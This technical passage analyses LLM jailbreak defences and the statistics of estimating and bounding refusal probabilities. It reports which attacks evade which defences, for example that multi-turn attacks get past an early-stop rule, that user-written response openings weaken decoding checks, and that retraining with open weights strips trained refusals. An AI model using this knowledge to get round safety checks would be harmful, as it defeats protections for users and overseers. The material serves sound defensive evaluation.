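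The average conceals large differences between kinds of attack, as the averages over the four models show.

| Kind of attack | Successful without the rule | Successful with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised wording | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Conversation over several turns | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The rule stopped none of the successful multi-turn attacks on any of the four models. On Mistral, it reduced the success rate of attacks that used optimised wording only from 56.7% to 53.3%. An adaptive user would soon settle on an approach that the rule misses.

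The zero rate of false alarms covers only harmless requests in plain form. The templates that the rule stops well are elaborate formats that harmless requests could share, so a novelist's request for a scene inside a complicated fictional frame would be a harder test. Running the rule also requires the full logits, or log-probabilities for chosen tokens, which in practice only the provider has.

### When the user controls tokens or holds the weights

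A user who writes the start of the response bypasses the position that most of these defences rely on. The studies of Refusal-Gated Decoding, LADE and the early-stop rule did not test this directly, but Lee and colleagues' results for LADE hint at the effect. Its accuracy was 96.6% when it used the first token of the response, 92.2% with the second and 84.5% with the third. The model had chosen the earlier tokens itself, so an opening written by an attacker would presumably lower accuracy further.

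A provider can avoid much of this by running the check on the request alone, before it adds the user's opening or applies a logit bias. The check then works as it would for any other request. The provider must be willing to return a refusal when the user asked for a continuation.

| Defence | Who must run it | User writes the opening | User holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to turn back | The developer, during training | Helps, by design | Stays until the user retrains the model |
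| Circuit breakers | The developer, during training | Helped considerably in *JULI* | Stays until the user retrains the model |
| Refusal-Gated Decoding | Whoever runs the model | Untested, and probably fails unless the check comes first | The user leaves it out |
| LADE | The provider, or a customer with log-probabilities | Untested, and probably weaker unless the check comes first | The user leaves it out |
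| Early-stop rule | Whoever has the full logits | Untested | The user leaves it out |

None of the three decoding defences hides token probabilities, either. If the API returns log-probabilities along with a greedy refusal, the user can still see which tokens were nearly chosen instead.

Only the trained defences remain when the weights are shared, and they are not permanent. Qi and colleagues found that retraining changes the probabilities of the first few tokens most, so they also designed a training objective that limits those changes. The objective makes refusals harder to remove, but only if whoever retrains the model uses it. It therefore suits a company that retrains its own model on customers' data and does not release the weights.

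## Measuring the refusal probability of a single request

To check whether a defence works, a developer has to estimate r(x) before and after applying it. The four common estimators need different kinds of access and fail in different ways.

| Estimator | What it needs | Cost for one request | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting refusals in sampled responses | Text-only access and a judge | A full response and a judgement for every sample | Chance, and mistakes by the judge |
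| Adding up the probabilities of refusal openings | Log-probabilities for chosen text | One short pass for each opening, no sampling | Refusals with other wording, and openings that lead to an answer |
| Asking the model whether it would refuse | Text, or the probabilities of two option tokens | One or two short requests | A gap between what the model predicts and what it does |
| Training a predictor | Many labelled examples | High at first, then very low | Requests unlike those in the training data |

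### Counting refusals in sampled responses

The most direct method is to send the same request n times at fixed settings and have a judge, usually another model, label each response. If k of them are refusals, the estimate is

r̂(x) = k / n

With 100 responses and a true r(x) of 0.9, the standard error is 3 percentage points.

For a harmful request, all n responses may well be refusals. The estimate is then exactly 1 and the standard error, calculated with r = 1, is zero, though nobody should conclude that the model can never fail. A confidence bound is more informative. If the failure probability is p, the chance of no failures in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

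p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 100 samples contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^0.01 = 0.0295, or about 3%. A request with a higher failure probability would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. When the number of samples n is large, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Samples, all of them refusals | 95% upper bound on failure probability |
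|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The bound applies to a single request that the evaluator chose before sampling. If 1,000 requests each have a 3% failure probability, about 48 of them will produce no failures in 100 samples, and an evaluator who then labels those 48 safe will be wrong about all of them. The samples must also be independent draws from the same system at the same settings, so 100 nearly identical responses at temperature 0 provide no evidence about the failure probability at temperature 1.

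### Mistakes by the judge

The calculation so far assumes that every label is right. Write s for the share of refusals that the judge recognises and f for the share of other responses that it wrongly labels as refusals. The refusal rate it will report, on average, is

q = s × r + f × (1 − r)

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested two ways of detecting refusals against human labels on 50 responses to harmful requests. Searching for phrases from a fixed list detected only 36% of the refusals, though it never labelled an answer as a refusal. A safety classifier based on Llama detected 84% of the refusals but also labelled 12% of the other responses as refusals. At these rates, if a model refuses a request 99% of the time, the measured refusal rate would be about 36% with the phrase list and about 83% with the classifier.

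An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the equation for r:

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

But 50 labelled responses are only enough to estimate s and f to within several percentage points, and both can change from one request to the next. Responses to the same request tend to be similar, so a judge that mislabels one will probably mislabel many. More samples reduce the error due to chance but not the error due to mislabelling.

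When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for failures and the true failure probability is 0.1%, it will flag about ten refusals in 1,000 samples, along with about one real failure. A person can sort these out by reading the eleven flagged responses. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the responses labelled as refusals, which nobody reads. If the judge misses 12% of failures, the upper bound on the failure probability after 100 samples with no detected failures rises from 2.95% to about 3.4%.

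Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about the rule. For *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 7,376 responses, eight per request from each of two models, using six written rulings for difficult cases. Under these rulings, an answer that stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the actionable detail counts as a refusal, and a reply that only asks for missing information counts as ambiguous. Detailed rules can make labels very consistent. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, report a Cohen's kappa of 0.934 between human and model labels on 100 responses, using a rubric with four types of refusal and five of compliance. That is much higher than one might expect from the agreement between Larsen's two judges, but it only shows that people and models can apply the same rubric in the same way.

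### Adding up the probabilities of refusal openings

An evaluator with log-probabilities can avoid both sampling and judging. Lu and colleagues take a set O of refusal openings and add up the probabilities that the model gives them:

P_refuse(x) = Σ_{o ∈ O} Π_t p(o_t | x, o₁, …, o_{t−1})

The product is the probability of one opening, and the sum adds these probabilities over the list of openings. The calculation needs probabilities for text that the model may not have written, and a top-k list often omits those probabilities.

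*Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes two versions from earlier work that need less computation. One adds up the probabilities of refusal tokens at the first position only. The other uses as its estimate the probability of a special token, which the developer must train the model to put at the start of each refusal.

The sum is correct only if no opening on the list begins with another. Lu and colleagues' list contains both "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill your request". If the model gives these probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the formula adds them to 0.9. The chance that a response begins with either is only 0.6, because every response that starts with the longer phrase also starts with the shorter one. Removing the longer phrase corrects the error. The list also contains "No,", which can begin a helpful answer to a yes-or-no question.

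*Prefix Probing* (2025) uses averages instead of a sum. It computes the mean log-probability per token for a set of refusal openings and for a set of agreeing openings, then compares the two. The resulting score can be used to rank requests, but it is not a probability.

Habibi and colleagues tested the log-probability of a single opening, "I can't", as a measure of how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was to refuse, summing over the two typographical forms of the apostrophe. In 11,000 labelled responses, about 88% of refusals began with this opening. On a balanced sample, though, its log-probability separated refusals from compliance with an AUROC of only 0.764.

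AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of refusals that score above a threshold against the share of compliant responses that do, as the threshold moves through all possible scores. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant response. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. An AUROC of 0.764 means that almost one in four such pairs is ranked in the wrong order.

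Refusals with other wording cannot account for all of the shortfall. Even if the 12% of refusals that lack the opening had the lowest scores, and the other 88% ranked above every compliant response, the AUROC would still be 0.88. So the model must have given "I can't" a higher probability on some requests that it answered than on some that it refused in those words. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because each label comes from one response. A request that the model refuses half the time can get either label, so even the exact value of r(x) would not rank such requests perfectly.

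Across 2,500 harmful requests, the mean probability of "I can't" was 63.1%, close to the 62.7% of harmful requests that the model refused in the full set. This measure may be adequate for estimating the overall refusal rate, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse a particular request.

### Refusals that help and answers that don't

Even a perfect estimate of how often a response opens with a refusal would not give the probability of harm. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) hand-labelled about 1,700 responses from an early version of ChatGPT and found a continuum between refusal and compliance. They counted as refusals 21 responses in which the model disavowed an answer and then gave it anyway, and 215 that answered a more acceptable question than the one asked.

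A response without a refusal opening can likewise be harmless, like GPT-5's safe completions or the broken text from a model with circuit breakers.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) therefore measures harm directly. It defines H_L as the total probability of all continuations that a judge would call harmful within L generated tokens:

H_L(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every harmful y of at most L tokens

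Nobody can list every continuation, so the method searches a limited tree of the most likely ones. The continuations it leaves out can matter a great deal. If the tree covers 70% of the total probability and the harmful continuations in it account for 0.1% of the total, the true probability of a harmful continuation could be anywhere from 0.1% to 30.1%.

### Asking the model

A quicker method is to describe the request to the model and ask whether it would refuse. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, did this mainly with LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. The model chose between two numbered options, and Long and colleagues read off the probability of the option that stood for refusing. Models can favour one number over another regardless of its meaning, so they asked twice with the numbers swapped and took the average:

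r̂_ask(x) = ½ × (q₁(x) + q₂(x))

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the refusing option in the two versions.

Long and colleagues warn that nobody has validated this as a measure of the model's actual refusal probability. They used it because sampling many responses would take too many resources and because it is hard to decide which phrases belong on a list of refusal phrases. The model refused somewhat more often when asked to judge a request than when it had to respond. The rank correlation between the two was 0.59, or 0.64 with a stricter threshold for counting a refusal. This correlation compares refusal rates across defence methods, so it shows that asking the model ranks the defences roughly correctly, but not whether its answer is accurate for any single request.

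In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested the method request by request. Four models predicted whether they would refuse a request and then received the same request in a new conversation. The test had 300 requests on sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | All requests | Usually answered (20–40% refusals) | Usually refused (60–80% refusals) |
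|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 |

The results in the last two columns are worse than they look. With three responses per request, "usually answered" generally means that the model answered two of them. Always predicting an answer would then be right 67% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.2 and more often than Llama. The small number of responses also undermines Gondil's observation that models almost never refuse a request between 40% and 60% of the time. Three responses can only give a refusal rate of 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a request that the model refuses half the time would nearly always fall outside that range.

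The definition of a refusal mattered here too. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. GPT-5.2 often declines part of a request and helps with the rest, and a yes-or-no question about refusing leaves unclear whether it should count such a response as a refusal.

There is also little evidence that a model can predict its own behaviour in such cases better than another model can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own responses failed to predict properties of longer responses. In one test, Llama 70B predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would give in to a user's hints, and GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. A refusal usually shows in the first few words, so it may be easier to predict than most properties of a long response, but a partial answer is no easier.

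### Training a predictor

If a different model can predict refusals as well as the model itself, a developer can train one for the purpose. The predictor g receives either the request alone or the request with the first k tokens of a response:

r̂(x) = g(x)  or  r̂(x, y₁, …, yₖ) = g(x, y₁, …, yₖ)

Reuter and Schulze made an early attempt to predict refusals from the request alone. They trained one classifier to recognise ChatGPT's refusals with 96.5% accuracy and used it to label responses to 10,000 questions from Quora. They then trained a second classifier on the questions and labels. It predicted with 75.9% accuracy whether ChatGPT would refuse each of 985 questions they had labelled by hand.

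This was only a modest success, because always predicting compliance would have been right about 69% of the time. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, and the sample had about two sincere questions for every three insincere ones. Reuter and Schulze point out that changing a single word, such as a politician's name, can turn an answer into a refusal. They sampled each question only once, and suggested that later work repeat each one and predict a probability.

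*RISA* (2026) gives its predictor more to work with. It reads the guarded model's final-layer activations for the request, and a method called Platt scaling then converts the raw score z into a probability by fitting two numbers, a and b:

r̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

This can correct a predictor that is too confident everywhere, but it cannot separate two requests with the same score. *RISA* also sets a limit on how far a request's activations may lie from those in the training data, and does not use the predictor for requests beyond that limit.

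*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor that also uses the start of the response. It estimates the chance that the response will be unsafe, which is closer to an elicitation probability than to 1 − r(x). *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a similar target, the expected harmfulness of the likely continuations.

To build the training data, Huang and colleagues let a model write 5 to 15 tokens, then sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens each. A judge model labelled each continuation as safe or unsafe. The predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, learned to estimate the unsafe share from the request and the 50 most likely tokens at each position in the partial response. It assessed 1,000 partial responses in 36 seconds.

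A target estimated from 16 samples is coarse. It can only be a multiple of 1/16, and 16 safe continuations out of 16 are compatible with a risk as high as 17%. Huang and colleagues compared these targets with ones from 128 samples and found a root-mean-square difference of 0.071. For 3.6% of the partial responses, the smaller sample led to a different decision about whether the response was safe.

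The judge also introduces error: it recognised 94.4% of unsafe responses in a public dataset and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. At those rates, a true risk of zero would be measured as 5.8% on average, and a true risk of 2% as 7.6%. Plain refusals are probably easier to label correctly than the safe responses in that dataset, so the actual error may be smaller. GPT-5 flagged 41.4% of the same safe responses, though this may be partly because it applied a stricter standard than the dataset's.

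As with chains of thought, the refusal probability r(x) is an average over all the ways a response could begin. A predictor that has seen ten tokens estimates only what will follow those ten, so an evaluator would have to sample several openings and average the predictions. Few outsiders could do this with the standard version of Huang and colleagues' predictor, since OpenAI's API lists at most 20 alternatives per token. A version that used only the sampled tokens did nearly as well on Qwen3-8B but clearly worse on Llama 3 8B.

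### Calibration

An estimator is calibrated if the model refuses 90% of the requests to which the estimator gives a 90% refusal probability, and likewise for every other probability. AUROC and accuracy do not measure this. The invented figures below illustrate a nearly calibrated estimator.

| Predicted refusal rate | Requests | Observed refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 12% |
| 50% | 100 | 47% |
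| 90% | 200 | 88% |
| 99% | 400 | 98.5% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It takes the gap between prediction and observation in each row and weights it by the row's share of requests:

ECE = 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.015

This is a very good result, but different patterns of refusal could produce the last row. The model may refuse each of those 400 requests 98.5% of the time, or it may always refuse 394 of them and always answer the other six. The table and the ECE would be the same in both cases, but in the second the estimator would be wrong by 99 percentage points on six requests.

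Published results show the same effect. In Gondil's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017, but for requests that it refused only sometimes, more than a fifth of its predictions were wrong. GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.095 and made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and target, is better at detecting such errors because it compares the prediction with the target for each request. On one dataset with Llama 3 8B, Huang and colleagues' predictor and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had almost the same ECE (0.099 and 0.100, respectively), but their Brier scores were 0.069 and 0.216. The comparison somewhat favours the new predictor because it was trained on targets of this kind, while most of the models it was compared with only classify existing text. Both scores also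 treat the targets from the 16 samples as the truth, so they cannot reveal a mistake that the judge made in both training and testing.

A Brier score is still an average, so the six badly wrong predictions in the invented example would add only about 0.006 to it. Huang and colleagues tested their predictor on nine combinations of model and dataset, and its total Brier score was above 0.006 in eight of them. An adaptive user needs to find only one of the six badly predicted requests, and the developer could not tell from either score that they exist.

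## Bounds for unsampled requests from the same source

It is easiest to infer how a model treats untested requests when the tested and untested requests are drawn independently from the same distribution. An evaluator can approximate this by testing a random sample from a large log of harmful requests and drawing conclusions about the rest of the log. Even then, a bound on failures can mean three different things.

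| Bound on | Example of the claim | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The average | At most 0.1% of responses to new requests are failures | A few requests may fail every time |
| Most requests | For 99% of new requests, r(x) is at least the stated value | r(x) may be zero for the other 1% |
| Every request | r(x) is at least the stated value, whatever x is | Nothing, if the claim is true |

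### The average failure probability

The average failure probability is

F = E[1 − r(X)]

where X is a random request from the distribution and E denotes the average over such requests. To bound F, the evaluator draws n requests, samples one response to each and counts the failures. Each response has probability F of being a failure, because chance enters both in the choice of request and in the sampling of the response. The formula for repeated samples of one request therefore applies here too. If none of 3,000 responses is a failure, the 95% upper bound on F is

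1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%

or about 0.1%. A service that receives 10 million such requests could still expect 10,000 failures without contradicting the test.

If the test does find failures, the evaluator can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as exact at any sample size. The upper bound of its one-sided version is the highest F at which the test would find that few failures 5% of the time. One failure in 3,000 responses gives an upper bound of 0.16%, and three give 0.26%. The lower bound is less useful because it is often zero when failures are rare, which makes it difficult to compare two models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 responses per model typically contain no failures, so an evaluator cannot tell whether further training made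 failures rarer.

For a fixed number of responses, the evaluator should test many requests rather than sample many responses to a few. Suppose that 1% of requests fail every time and the rest never do, so F is 1%. An evaluator who draws 3,000 requests and tests each once is almost certain to see failures. One who samples 100 responses to each of 30 requests also has 3,000 responses, but has a 74% chance of picking none of the bad requests. Treating the responses as independent trials would then give an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

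If a developer tests 20 versions of a system on 3,000 requests each and releases one that had no failures, its clean record may be luck. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% error allowance by 20, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the average risk of a guarded model partly through the binomial distribution. It also has a procedure for certifying many configurations while limiting the chance of any false certificate.

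### Why training requests cannot serve as the test

The bound is valid only if the tested requests are no more likely to be refused than the untested ones. Requests from the training data violate this condition, because training pushed the model to refuse them. In the extreme case, a filter could store 3,000 harmful requests and block only those, and it would have no failures when tested on them.

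The evaluator needs a held-out set, meaning requests that played no part in training or adjusting the model, its filters or the estimator. Once a developer repairs the failures found on a held-out set, those requests have become training data, and the evaluator needs new ones to compute the next bound.

Statistical theory does allow some reuse, at a price. Take a filter that a program of b bits can describe, in a language fixed beforehand. If the filter makes no mistakes on the n requests that the developer used to choose it, its error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

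(b × ln 2 + ln 20) / n

With b = 0, this is the held-out bound of about 3/n. With 3,000 requests and a 1,000-bit filter, the bound is 23%. The filter that stores its requests needs far more than 1,000 bits, so its bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives more refined bounds from the same family for models that judge safety. These bounds hold for all candidate judges at once, so a developer may pick a judge after seeing the sample. According to the paper, the model's weights, decoding procedure, system instructions and request distribution must stay fixed between the test and deployment. A change that alters the distribution of requests and responses requires a new calculation.

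In a log of real traffic, one user may send fifty versions of the same request, and a random split will put some in the training data and some in the held-out set. The bound is still valid for the rest of that log, but it will be too optimistic for new users, because the model was not trained on any version of their requests. To make a claim about new users, a developer should put all of each user's requests on the same side of the split and count users, not requests, as the independent draws.

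### Using an estimator to tighten the bound

Labelled responses are expensive, while an estimator such as a trained predictor can score a million requests cheaply. Its scores may be biased, so the evaluator cannot simply average them. The solution is to split the failure probability into a predicted part and an error:

1 − r(x) = (1 − r̂(x)) + (r̂(x) − r(x))

The evaluator can average the predicted part over a very large number of unlabelled requests and only needs labels for the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a general method. With N unlabelled requests x̃ⱼ and n labelled ones xᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the response was a refusal and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

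F̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ (1 − r̂(x̃ⱼ)) + (1/n) Σᵢ (r̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The second average removes the estimator's bias, however large it is. The 95% interval is

F̂ ± 1.96 × √(σ²_error / n + σ²_pred / N)

where σ²_error is the variance of r̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ and σ²_pred is the variance of the predictions. Since N is large, the width depends almost entirely on how variable the errors are.

Suppose F is 5% and the evaluator has 3,000 labelled requests and a million unlabelled ones. The labels have a variance of 0.0475, so using them alone gives an interval of ±0.78 percentage points. If the estimator's errors have a variance of 0.01 and its predictions have a variance of 0.0375, using the predictions as well narrows the interval to ±0.36 points. The evaluator would need about 14,000 labelled requests to match that with labels alone.

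A poor estimator's errors can vary more than the labels do, which widens the interval. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a tuning parameter that sets how much weight the predictions get. At zero weight, the method uses only the labels.

How much an estimator helps also depends on whether failures are concentrated in requests it can recognise. If 5% of requests always fail and the rest never do, a perfect estimator predicts every label without error. If every request instead fails 5% of the time, a perfect estimator gives 0.05 for all of them, which doesn't help predict individual labels, so the interval is as wide as before.

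The standard interval can be badly wrong for very rare failures because it relies on an approximation from the central limit theorem. If an estimator predicts certain refusal for every request and all 3,000 labelled responses are refusals, every error is zero, and the formula gives F = 0 with an interval of zero width. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that avoid this approximation, but without further assumptions, no interval can reliably be tighter than the plain held-out bound after a test with no failures. If the model failed on a scattered 0.09% of requests that the estimator scored as safe, 3,000 labelled requests would miss all of these failures about 7% of the time, and the unlabelled requests would not reveal them. A valid 95% bound therefore has to allow for a failure rate that high.

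The estimator must also be independent of the labelled requests. If it learned from them, its errors will be smaller on them than on other requests, and the correction will be too small.

### A bound for most new requests

The average does not show which requests fail. To decide how to handle each request, for example whether to send it to a stronger filter, a developer needs a lower bound on r(x) for each new x. Conformal prediction gives one that holds for most requests. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual version, which puts a margin on both sides of a prediction. For refusals, only the margin below the prediction matters, because the dangerous mistake is to predict more refusals than occur.

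The evaluator takes n calibration requests that the estimator has not seen, with known refusal probabilities, and computes each error:

eᵢ = r̂(xᵢ) − r(xᵢ)

A positive error means that the estimator was too optimistic. Now draw one more request from the same distribution. Its error, e_new, is one of n + 1 errors that all arose in the same way, so it is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance that e_new is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is therefore at least k/(n + 1). To make this chance at least 1 − α, the evaluator chooses

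k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and takes the k-th smallest error as the margin, q. With probability at least 1 − α, e_new ≤ q, which rearranges to

r(x_new) ≥ r̂(x_new) − q

With n = 999 and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.08, a new request with a predicted refusal probability of 0.97 gets a lower bound of 0.89. The method works with any estimator, but a bad one produces a large margin. At α = 1%, it needs at least 99 calibration requests, because with fewer, k exceeds n.

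The guarantee exempts 1% of new requests, or 100,000 in 10 million, and on those r(x) may fall below the bound by any amount. The invented estimator described earlier predicted a 99% refusal rate for each of 400 requests, of which the model always refused 394 and always answered six. If all 999 calibration requests followed this pattern, about 15 would have an error of 0.99 and the rest an error of −0.01. With α = 1%, the margin is 0.99 and the lower bound is zero. With α = 2%, the margin is −0.01 and the lower bound is 1, which would mean the model always refuses. Both bounds are valid, but the second is valid only because the requests the model always answers fall within the exempt 2%, so the bound has to be read together with α.

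The 1% is also an average over the calibration sets that the evaluator might have drawn. For a particular set of 999, typically 0.7% to 1.3% of new requests break the bound, but for about one set in 20 the share is above 1.6%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the share is at most 1% can use the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several methods with this stronger guarantee, and notes that these guarantees still average over the new requests.

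Statisticians call the guarantee marginal because it applies to the distribution as a whole, not to each part of it. If a developer waives the strong filter for the requests with the highest lower bounds, those requests will include the ones that the estimator overrated most. The share of broken bounds among them may therefore be well above 1%.

### Why one response per calibration request is not enough

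The derivation used the true r(x) of each calibration request, but an evaluator has only a measurement of it. One response to each request was enough for the average bound, but Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that it is not enough to bound individual refusal probabilities.

Barber studied intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome when each input has only one observed outcome. She required only that the interval contain the true probability for a share 1 − α of new inputs, whatever the distribution. Any method that achieves this must also produce intervals that contain the outcome, 0 or 1, equally often. When outcomes are noisy, these intervals must be wide, and more data does not narrow them. Suppose every request fails with probability exactly 1%. At 99% coverage, Barber's formula gives a minimum average width of 0.5, so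 the upper bound on the failure probability would have to average at least 50%, even after a billion requests.

One response per request cannot distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time on every request from one that always fails on 1% of requests, so a method that must be right in both cases cannot report 1% for every request. Strictly, the theorem applies when no single input has a positive probability. This is not true of short greetings that thousands of users send, but it is nearly true of longer requests, which rarely recur.

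Repeated sampling solves the problem but requires many responses. The evaluator can sample 100 responses to each calibration request, compute a 99% lower confidence bound on each r(x), and use those bounds in place of the true values. The final bound then holds for at least 98% of new requests, because the two error allowances add up to 2%. But even if all 100 responses are refusals, the lower bound on r(x) is only 95.5%, so the method cannot certify a failure probability below 4.5% unless the estimator is unduly pessimistic. Certifying 0.1% would take about 4,600 responses to each of 999 requests, or 4.6 million in total, compared with 3,000 to bound the average failure probability at 0.1%.

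### Predicting the time to the first unsafe response

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, avoid measuring the probability. They ask how many responses one can sample for a request before the first unsafe one appears. For request x this number is

T = the smallest j ≥ 1 for which response j is unsafe

If the responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p(x), T averages 1/p(x). For a new request, the method predicts a lower bound L(x) such that T ≥ L(x) for a chosen share of requests, such as 90%.

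T may be in the millions, and the evaluator has to stop long before that. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived at least until then. Statisticians call such observations censored, and Davidov and colleagues adapt methods from survival analysis, the field that deals with them.

The evaluator first trains a model on one set of requests to predict quantiles of T. The quantile q_τ(x) is the number of responses within which a share τ of attempts at request x would produce an unsafe one. If these predictions were perfect, q₀.₁(x) would be the right bound for 90% coverage. Because they are not, the evaluator uses a separate calibration set to choose τ. For each candidate τ, the evaluator estimates how often an unsafe response comes before q_τ(x), then picks the largest τ for which the estimates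 at that value and all smaller ones are at most 10%.

A calibration request contributes to this estimate only if the evaluator was prepared to sample it at least q_τ(x) times. Stopping earlier wastes the responses already sampled, and continuing past the largest quantile of interest wastes the extra ones. Davidov and colleagues therefore randomly assign each request either its full allotment, f(x), or nothing. A request chosen with probability 1/4 counts four times in the estimate, to represent similar requests that received nothing.

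The probabilities πᵢ are chosen to keep these weights small on average without exceeding the total budget. Apart from a cap at 1, the solution is

πᵢ ∝ 1 / √f(xᵢ)

A request that needs 400 responses is thus half as likely to be chosen as one that needs 100. The evaluator must make the choice before sampling begins. Extending the budget for requests that looked close to failing would make the censoring depend on the outcome and invalidate the estimate.

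Large weights make the estimate unstable, so the method also caps f(x) at a maximum M, which limits the bounds it can predict. M is the largest permitted weight, γ, times the average budget per request. With γ = 2 and an average of ten responses per request, no predicted bound can exceed 20.

### What the guarantee delivers

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the share of new requests for which T ≥ L(x) is at least

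1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n)

where n is the number of calibration requests. The result holds for any model, any request distribution and any quality of predictor, and the responses to one request may depend on each other. The requests themselves must be independent draws from one distribution.

The last term is not negligible. Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 synthetic requests, with 45,000 for calibration and γ = 10. Nine-tenths of the requests had an unsafe probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the rest between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. At δ = 5% the term is 11.7 percentage points, so a target of 90% coverage guarantees only 78.3%. Measured coverage nevertheless stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied less between runs than with any simpler allocation. The uncalibrated predictor missed the target, and a scheme that allocated responses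 without regard to the request fell far short of it when the budget was small.

Another experiment used 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for testing whether models produce toxic text. The small model Llama 3.2 1B completed each sentence from its first half, producing about 30 million responses in all, and the classifier Detoxify marked each response as toxic or not. With 20% of the sentences used for calibration and γ = 2, the guaranteed coverage at δ = 5% is 85.6%. The measured coverage was again near 90%, and the predicted bounds grew longer as the budget increased. The uncalibrated predictor erred in the other direction this time, giving bounds that were too cautious.

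This is good evidence that the calibration works, but the experiment tested toxic sentence completions, not refusals. Davidov and colleagues also treated the classifier's labels as the truth because nobody could label millions of responses by hand. As they acknowledge, the guarantee is marginal, so the 90% coverage may not hold for requests selected for their high bounds.

### From a waiting time to a failure probability

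A lower bound on T is not a bound on r(x). One difference is in what counts as a failure, since a response can be safe without being a refusal. But even if the two always coincided, T would still be the result of chance. For a request with failure probability p and independent responses,

P(T ≥ L) = (1 − p)^(L − 1)

Suppose that the predicted bound is 100 for every request and that 90% of requests have no failure in their first 99 samples. If all requests have the same failure probability p, then (1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.9, so p is about 0.1%. But the bound is also correct for 90% of requests if those requests never fail and the other 10% fail every time.

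A weaker statement about the failure probability p does follow. If the predicted waiting time is 100 with 90% coverage, the chance of failing before then is at most 10% on average over requests, so at most a fifth of requests can have a chance of 50% or more. For the remaining requests, at least 80% of the total, (1 − p)⁹⁹ is above 0.5, so p is below 0.7%. This conversion requires independent responses, whereas the original guarantee does not.

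Waiting times may still be the more useful measure for some decisions. A provider that wants to cap how often a user can regenerate a response needs to know how many attempts are usually safe, and T measures this directly.

### Why no such bound holds for every request

Barber and colleagues illustrate the weakness of marginal guarantees with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. A conditional guarantee would rule this out by requiring 95% coverage for each patient.

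Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that any method providing the guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. A refusal probability lies between 0 and 1, so the equivalent here is a lower bound of zero.

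Two models can behave identically on every request except x, which is not in the sample. One refuses x 99% of the time and the other never refuses it. An evaluator who has tested only other requests gets the same data from both. A valid lower bound on the second model's probability of refusing x must be zero, so the evaluator has to report zero for the first model as well, however many other requests are tested.

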